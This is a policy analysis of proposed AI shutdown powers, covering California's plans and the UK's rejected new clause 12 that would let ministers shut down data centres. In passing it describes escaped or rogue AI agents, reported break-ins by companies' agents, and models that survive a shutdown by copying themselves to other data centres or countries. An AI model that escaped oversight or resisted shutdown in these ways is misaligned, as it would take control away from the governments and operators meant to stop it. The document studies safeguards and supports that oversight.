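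The federal government has been hostile to state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that threatened to override them, which Newsom's office attacked in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025). An executive order alone cannot override a state law, but Congress could, and the Justice Department can challenge one in court. Kuang reports that Trump wants faster AI development because of competition from China and that he called the September appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

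A stronger argument against state regulation is that a model serves customers everywhere, so a California shutdown order could take it away from people in Texas or France who cannot vote in California. Fifty states with different shutdown triggers could also give a company contradictory instructions. A shutdown might interfere with national defence, a federal responsibility, although a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

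Newsom replies that California is filling a vacuum. He has asked Congress and Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His supporters can also point out that state standards often have effects elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

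The comparison with pork supports state safety standards better than it supports a worldwide shutdown. Farmers could still sell other pork outside California, but a worldwide shutdown would leave a customer in Texas without the model. A state order limited to Californian users would respect other states' authority, but it would not stop an escaped agent. The best solution would be a federal power with the safeguards in California's report. Until Congress creates one, a narrow state power that applies only after a company refuses to act seems better than none, provided that a court can review each order quickly.

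Newsom also has a political interest in the subject, since Kuang describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028 and his announcements attack Trump at length. But the proposals don't depend on him alone, because Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

In the week of the report's release, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. Parag Amin, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, compared a compulsory kill switch to a fire extinguisher that a business must keep for emergencies. The comparison fits the company's duty, but the state's power would be more like a fire marshal's power to close a building. California's legislators can introduce bills to create that power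 when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

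## The British proposal to shut down data centres

In 2026, a dozen British MPs proposed a clause that would create a power to shut down the data centre where a model runs. A campaign group worked with them on the clause, which is far more detailed than any of the declarations, but the government rejected it. California's officials later proposed that the state could order a company to stop its model.

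### ControlAI and new clause 12

Britain inherited its only cross-sector cyber-security rules from the European Union. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update them and extend them to data-centre operators and large IT firms, among others. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds, to propose new clause 12, an addition to the bill, but it doesn't say who wrote which parts.

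Eleven other MPs put their names to the clause, a small group but, like the Pro-Human signatories, a politically varied one. Seven were Labour members, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. The others were a Welsh nationalist, an independent and two Conservatives, one of them the former science minister George Freeman.

Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, as saying that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats on its own soil.

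### What counts as an emergency

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. It would not require those regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made them.

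The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a network or information system that the bill protects.
2. An AI system has caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

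The clause covers "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so there could be an emergency even if an AI system did what its users told it to, for example if criminals used it to break into the electricity grid. In this respect the clause is broader than most of the American bill's definitions of an incident, which concern models that hide, resist or pursue goals of their own.

In another respect the clause is surprisingly narrow, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. If a gang adapted an open-weight model and ran its own copy on rented machines in London, few people could use that copy, so on a literal reading the Secretary could not act against it. A government lawyer might argue that the "system" is the original model, which anyone can download, but it would be unwise to leave that question to a court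 during an attack.

The same wording undermines Miotti's claim that the clause would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. A developer still training a model would not have made it available to the public, and might not have compromised any network. The clause would therefore give the Secretary no power to stop the training, although it would require data centres used for training to install shutdown equipment.

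ControlAI also said that the clause could become the first law to define superintelligence, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This overstates the text. Those words appear only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies, and the clause says that systems that can do these things include those "described as 'superintelligent AI'". Superintelligence is therefore an example of a dangerous system, and no shutdown would depend on it. It would also be an odd definition, because it concerns the damage a system can do and doesn't mention whether the system is more intelligent than people.

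### Equipment, drills and the High Court

The regulations would have to make data-centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the Secretary a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before reopening.

An operator that neglected these duties would commit an offence. Regulations could let the Secretary close its premises or turn off its systems directly after an offence, or when one "may be about to" happen. However, the clause does not make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself, so the regulations would need to deal with an operator that had installed the equipment and held every drill but refused to switch anything off.

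When the Secretary uses the direct powers, the operator must receive written notice with reasons and can apply to the High Court, which may cancel or change the requirements or order compensation. An operator that simply obeys the first order does not have these protections and would have to ask for judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the clause refers to notice "of the action taken", which suggests that it comes afterwards.

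The British proposal provides for more openness than the American bill. Parliament would receive a report on each order within seven days, and the Secretary would have to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses.

The clause covers the five questions for a shutdown provision quite well. Data-centre operators must be able to stop the system, and the Secretary gives the order when a compromise poses a catastrophic risk. The order can shut down either an AI system or a whole building. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, the clause provides for drills to test the switch and defines how a shutdown ends. Its main weakness is that nobody independent has to confirm the emergency or watch the drills.

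### Buildings instead of developers

Sobel's clause gives duties to data-centre operators, whereas most other shutdown proposals give them to the company that develops or sells a model. This has advantages. The Secretary would not need the cooperation of a developer in California, or even to know who the developer was. Cutting power to the machines would also stop any stolen or open-weight model running on them. The American bill did not cover the building's owner in the Brown University researchers' scenario of a rogue cyber agent, but a British data-centre operator would have duties under Sobel's clause.

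But an operator may know very little about what the machines it houses do. In many data centres, customers bring their own servers and the operator supplies space, electricity and cooling. Such an operator could cut the power to one customer's cabinets, but it could not pick out one AI system among the programs running there.

Closing one data centre may not stop a model. Large cloud companies spread a service over several data centres so that it survives a failure in one. If a model runs on such a service, the service may send the model's requests to another centre within minutes. The Secretary would then have to close every data centre that could run the model or get the cloud company to stop it.

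### From the Commons to the Lords

The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026 alongside many other amendments. In the transcript, Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel points out that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill: Remaining Stages* lists the three amendments that went to a vote, which did not include new clause 12. MPs rejected all three, with 246 to 258 votes against each, so the clause would have had little chance without the government's support. The bill then passed without a vote.

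The minister, Kanishka Narayan, preferred laws that don't single out one technology. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, accepted this "where possible" but asked him to consider risks specific to particular technologies (Hansard, 2026). Narayan agreed to work with her. His preference counts somewhat against Sobel's clause, because an ordinary computer worm could spread from a data centre and do as much damage as an AI agent, and the clause would give the Secretary no power to stop it.

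Part 4 of the bill also gives the Secretary a more general power to direct regulated bodies in the interests of national security. Because the bill regulates data centres, a minister might be able to use this power to order a shutdown. Sobel's clause would have added preparation, since a direction is of little use if the operator has never practised carrying one out.

In August the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). His version would extend the duties to AI providers, meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. This would help when a model moves between buildings, because the provider can stop it everywhere. Operators and providers that failed in their duties could face up to two years in prison.

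He also widened the definition of an emergency to cover any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include the gang's private copy. The Secretary still could not order that copy alone to be shut down, because the power over individual systems remained limited to those deployed on a substantial scale. The only remedy would be to close the data centre, which meant using the more harmful of the two powers against a small target. This looks like a drafting mistake.

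Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their agents, which Sobel could not cite in June. Clement-Jones's amendment was scheduled for Grand Committee, where peers debate amendments but do not vote, so it could not pass there against the government's wishes.

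### The government's refusal

The government rejected the proposal in September. Its reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, was that blocking access to a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still access or develop it elsewhere. Hale (2026) took the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* from a blunter version of this argument, in which the superintelligences come from the United States.

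How good the objection is depends on where the machines are and how the harm reaches Britain.

| Emergency | Effect of shutting down British data centres |
|---|---|
| An agent on rented machines in London attacks British hospitals | Stops the agent, unless it has copies elsewhere |
| An agent has copied itself to data centres in six countries | Removes the British copies only |
| A British power company relies on a faulty model that runs in Ireland | None, but the company could disconnect itself |
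| Criminals abroad use a model on foreign servers to attack British banks | None |
| An American developer loses control of a superintelligence | Little or none |

The government is clearly right about the last two cases, and the last worries ControlAI most. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If someone builds a superintelligence soon, they will probably do it outside Britain.

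The objection is much weaker in the case of the London agent. The clause would stop machines that are doing damage, whereas the objection assumes that its purpose is to keep British users away from a model. An attack from London does harm even if the same model is available in Texas. An escaped agent could also quite plausibly rent machines around London, since so much of Europe's data-centre capacity is there.

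If an agent has spread to Britain and five other countries, a British shutdown is useful only if the other five governments act as well. This is a reason for governments to coordinate, but a weak argument against giving Britain the power to shut down data centres, because Britain could not do its part without it.

For the power company, the best remedy is an order to stop using the faulty model, and ministers were seeking the power to make similar orders. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes government amendments that would let the Secretary order providers of essential services to restrict, remove or disable a supplier's products. An order would have to address a national security risk and be necessary and proportionate. It could apply to suppliers based abroad and to services provided from abroad. The amendments are not specific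 to AI, and their consultation duties and compliance periods suit the gradual removal of a risky supplier better than an emergency. But they rest on the premise that stopping the use of a product in Britain can be worthwhile even if the rest of the world goes on using it.

Ministers had apparently considered going further. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. They would seem to have little reason to explore such powers if restricting access does so little.

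### The cost of closing a shared building

The practical objection to the clause, which is stronger than the government's, is that shutting down a data centre could cut off hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations* said this meant that losing them would be treated like losing energy or water.

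Onwurah told the Commons that Amazon and Microsoft hold between 70% and 80% of the British public cloud market, and that the health service and the tax authority have multi-year contracts with them. The government does not track exactly how much it depends on the two companies, so a Secretary who closed one of their data centres could not be sure which public services would fail. The closure might cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which the clause itself counts as a catastrophic risk.

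Suppose closing a shared data centre for a day would cost its customers £50 million, and the attack would otherwise do £2 billion of damage. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, put the cost of the 2025 cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, so £2 billion is realistic for a serious attack. The shutdown would be worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5% chance of stopping the attack. The chance might be below 2.5% if the agent had copies abroad. Money is also a poor measure of the harm if a hospital loses access to its patients' records.

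Supporters can answer that these are powers of last resort, and that a day without banking is a small harm next to a threat Sobel compares to a nuclear strike. This is convincing for a threat of that size, but the clause sets a much lower threshold. It also does not require the Secretary to try shutting down the AI system before closing the data centre, to weigh the harm to other customers, or to warn them. Adding a sentence on each of these requirements would have answered much of the objection.

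Shutdown drills are a better answer because they show an operator which customers share which machines, and the operator may then move hospitals off machines that also run AI before an emergency. Shutting down a data centre built only for AI would harm fewer unrelated customers, although a hospital may still use one of the models running there.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power was necessary but solved only half the problem, because foreign suppliers could still switch off services Britain relies on. He sells an alternative to those suppliers, but his concern is reasonable. Four days before the Commons debate, British users had lost two Anthropic models because of the order from Washington, which Onwurah mentioned in her speech, and a British kill switch would not have kept those models running.

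### The October clause and the Manchester Compact

The government did decide to add an AI provision to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again. Later regulations would set out the details, after consultation with industry. Smith reads the amendment as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down.

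Smith complained that Parliament had little time to examine the clause. The last main stage for amendments was due on Monday 26 October, a week after the government published the clause, and the Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill in June. Smith also warned that regulation could delay access to new models, and cited research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI during those delays, so the figure is weak evidence of how much delay the new law would add. The government's plans for the bill did not include Sobel and Clement-Jones's shutdown powers.

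In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand", Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

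This is at least consistent with the refusal. If the main danger comes from systems abroad, Britain needs other countries to control them, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the G20 is a difficult place to start, because its members agreed only in September to advise against new regulators for AI. Negotiators will decide whether "human oversight" includes an off-switch. If it does, each government will need the power and the equipment to stop systems on its own territory, and Britain will have to return to the question that Sobel's clause was meant to answer.
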